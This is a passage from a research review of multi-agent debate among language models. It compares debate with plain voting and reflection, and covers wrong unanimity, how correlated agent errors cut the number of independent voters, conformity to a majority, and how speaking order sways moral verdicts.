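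Liu and colleagues trained models to be better critics. A model solved a mathematics problem several times, read two of its own solutions, often with conflicting answers, and then tried again, with a reward for a correct answer. They then compared debate among five copies of a model with a plain vote among the same copies. This comparison separates improvement in the first answers from improvement in the discussion.

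| Experiment | Model | Tests | Plain vote | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, best ordinary debate | Qwen2.5-7B | 7 mixed tests | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Choi and colleagues, best ordinary debate | Llama-3.1-8B | 7 mixed tests | 72.4% | 69.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues, confidence and variety | Qwen2.5-7B | 6 mixed tests | 74.3% | 76.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues, confidence and variety | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 mixed tests | 68.5% | 70.8% |
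| Liu and colleagues, ordinary training | Qwen3-8B | 4 mathematics tests | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, training for debate | Qwen3-8B | 4 mathematics tests | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Discussion lowered scores by 0.6 points before training and raised them by 4.9 points afterward. Almost all of the gain came from three short competition tests, two of which have only 30 questions. On the fourth test, which has 500 questions, discussion added 0.2 points. Smaller models gained less, with 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and about 2 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

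A plain vote with more voters might have done as well as the debate. On the three short tests, a plain vote among 32 answers from the debate-trained model averaged 57.1%, compared with 52.7% for the debate. The debate produced only ten answers per question, two from each agent, but the agents also had to read the first five answers before writing the second five. Finding out which method uses compute better would require giving both the same amount.

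None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. A model that is better at spotting flawed arguments would have a higher correction rate, but it would also start with fewer mistakes.

### Large gains on logic puzzles

Wu and colleagues report much larger gains on puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie, and a spy may do either. Groups of agents, usually three, had to work out each character's role from what the characters said. The agents discussed one character at a time, revised their answers after each discussion, and voted at the end. With four characters, the share of puzzles the group solved completely rose from 17% in the first vote to 69% after discussion. With eight, it rose from 3% to 36%.

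The plain vote was unusually weak here. Before discussion, the average agent solved 35% of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the vote did. Most groups mixed strong and weak models, so two weak agents could outvote a strong one. The group also voted on each character separately, which can combine parts of different solutions into one that makes no sense. In such a group, the strongest agent working alone may be a better benchmark than the vote. Wu and colleagues found that the strongest agent's ability largely set the limit on how well the group could do.

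The puzzles also suit discussion because an agent can check a proposed solution against the characters' statements, so it doesn't have to trust its peers. But the experiment may exaggerate the benefit of discussion. Agents had many chances to revise their answers, and the researchers did not test whether reflection would have helped as much. Also, when the final vote on a character was tied, another model, such as GPT-5, chose the answer.

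Starting without a clear majority was associated with an increase of about 8 percentage points in correctly identified roles. A second full round of discussion made no significant difference.

### Wrong unanimity

Discussion can change how reliably agreement indicates a correct answer, even when it barely changes accuracy. Batra and colleagues compared debate among three copies of a small model with both the first vote and reflection. After three rounds, debate was slightly more accurate than the first vote, but all three agents agreed on the same wrong answer more often.

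| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate compared with the first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate compared with reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's overall accuracy gain could be due to chance. Debate raised its accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%. These comparisons leave out questions on which an agent gave no readable answer. Including them would have made debate appear to gain about 3 points, mostly because unreadable answers were more common in the first round and counted against the vote.

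Unanimous wrong answers matter most when people treat agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to use. After twelve rounds on 600 questions, the debating Qwen agents were unanimous on 99.3%, compared with 83.6% for agents that only reflected. A system that referred split decisions to a person would therefore have referred fewer than 1% of the questions after debate and 16% after reflection. But the debating agents were also unanimously wrong more often, on 13.7% of the questions with a reference answer, compared with 8.8% after reflection.

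### Counting independent voters

The number of effective independent voters shows how much error correction is left in the final vote. Batra and colleagues mark each agent right or wrong on each question and calculate the correlation ρ between the agents' results. If one vote has variance v, the average of three votes has variance v(1 + 2ρ)/3. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. The two are equal when

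n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

If the agents' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and three agents count as three independent voters. If ρ is 0.5, they count as 1.5, and if they are always right or wrong together, they count as one. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided them, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97. After twelve rounds of reflection, they counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

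Liu and colleagues use the general formula for the number of independent voters that N agents are equivalent to, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. Adding more agents does little once their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent voters and a hundred to 1.98, and adding more never brings the total to two.

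Part of the correlation between agents is unrelated to discussion, because the same questions are hard for copies of one model. After three rounds of reflection, three agents were equivalent to only 1.27 to 1.62 independent voters over all the questions with a reference answer. Debate reduced that number to 1.07 on all three models.

A value close to one isn't necessarily bad, because agents that all come to accept the right answer also become correlated. On a hidden-profile task, where a plain vote must fail, the group needs this agreement. The loss of independence is justified only if accuracy improves, and in Batra's debates it improved by about one point at most.

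Most of the loss happened early. On Qwen and Gemma, about nine in ten debating groups made no further changes to their answers after the first round of discussion. Between rounds 6 and 11, the agents produced about eight million tokens (words or parts of words), while the results moved by half a point.

### Useful revision and majority pressure

A majority can suppress corrections that agents would have made alone. When the initial majority was wrong, Batra's debates ended with all three agents on that wrong answer 76% of the time on both Qwen and Llama. When agents reflected alone instead, this happened 54% of the time on Qwen and 43% on Llama. The difference is the clearest evidence that peers, and not just hard questions, kept agents from correcting the mistake.

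When agents began a debate split two to one and ended in agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. For Qwen and Gemma, this share was about the same whether the group's final answer was right or wrong.

In Wu's logic puzzles, agents that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority recovered in 34.4% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% on GPT-5 mini and as few as 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The study had no reflection control, so the 3.6% figure could be due to weak reasoning as well as social pressure. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they were most strongly associated with the group's final accuracy, especially on the larger puzzles.

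Peer influence had mixed results in Hao and colleagues' stricter test of conformity, which counts only agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone. Of the 960 agents that then adopted a peer's answer, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Agents were more receptive to right answers than to wrong ones. After an adjustment for how many peers supported the agent's own answer, agents that were wrong adopted a right answer 33% of the time when a peer offered one, while agents that were right switched to a wrong answer 24% of the time. By the break-even formula, discussion at these rates would improve any group whose accuracy was below about 58%, if someone always offered the right answer. But among wrong agents that had kept their answer alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was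 right.

The same researchers tried to prevent harmful conformity with a prompt that encouraged independent judgement. They could predict fairly well which agents would follow their peers, but not which ones would be wrong to do so. When they gave the prompt to the 20% of agents most likely to follow, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and useful ones by 2.1, with no measurable change in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to select agents that were right but at high risk of being misled, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

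As in Choi's calculation, the large gain required knowing which answers were right. Hao and colleagues therefore recommend debate mainly for tasks where something outside the discussion can check the answers.

### Questions with no right answer

Moral and policy questions may have no agreed answers against which to check whether discussion helped. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, instead measured how the discussion's setup affected the verdict. They used the 1,000 everyday conflicts that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated who was at fault, in pairs or all together, for up to four rounds.

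When two agents gave their verdicts at the same time and then read each other's, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude, while Claude changed in 28.2%. Against Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 6 of the 1,000 debates, while Gemini changed in 412. GPT-4.1 was also the most lenient at the start. It cleared the poster in about 80% of cases, compared with just over half for the other two. Adding a stubborn and lenient agent to a group is therefore likely to make the group's verdicts more lenient, however good that agent's reasons are.

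The pattern changed when the agents spoke in turn. When Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%. In a statistical model of all the debates, each verdict GPT-4.1 saw from earlier in the same round multiplied its odds of choosing that verdict by 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and close to 1 for Claude.

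GPT-4.1 was the agent least likely to change its verdict after stating one, and the most likely to adopt another agent's verdict before stating its own. Batra and colleagues found that the models they tested gave extra weight to text labelled as their own. This may be one reason for the difference, since an agent that speaks second has no earlier verdict of its own to favour.

Speaking order also mattered in groups of three. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group cleared the person in more than 70% of cases, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The three agents almost always reached a consensus, so someone reading the transcripts would have seen little sign that a different order could have changed the verdict.

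In the simultaneous debates, prompts that gave agreement the same priority as correctness made all three models change their verdicts more often, but the share of debates that ended in agreement did not rise. Both agents can change their verdicts in the same round and still disagree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so some individual verdicts might change on a repeat run. They also used models without explicit reasoning, and newer models may behave differently.

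Debate also creates the most agreement on questions without a clear answer, where there is the least reason to expect it. In Batra's experiments on Qwen, the share of unanimous groups was 37 percentage points higher with debate than with reflection for moral trade-offs, and 34 points higher for public policy. One question was whether a school should separate pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the strongest and weakest. On questions with a clear moral answer, debate added almost no agreement because the agents agreed from the start.

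A plain vote on the school question would have shown that the agents were divided, which the people responsible for the decision might want to know. If a group discusses such a question, it can record each agent's verdict first, then repeat the discussion with a different speaking order. If the group's verdict changes with the order, the agents' agreement is weak evidence for the merits of either policy.
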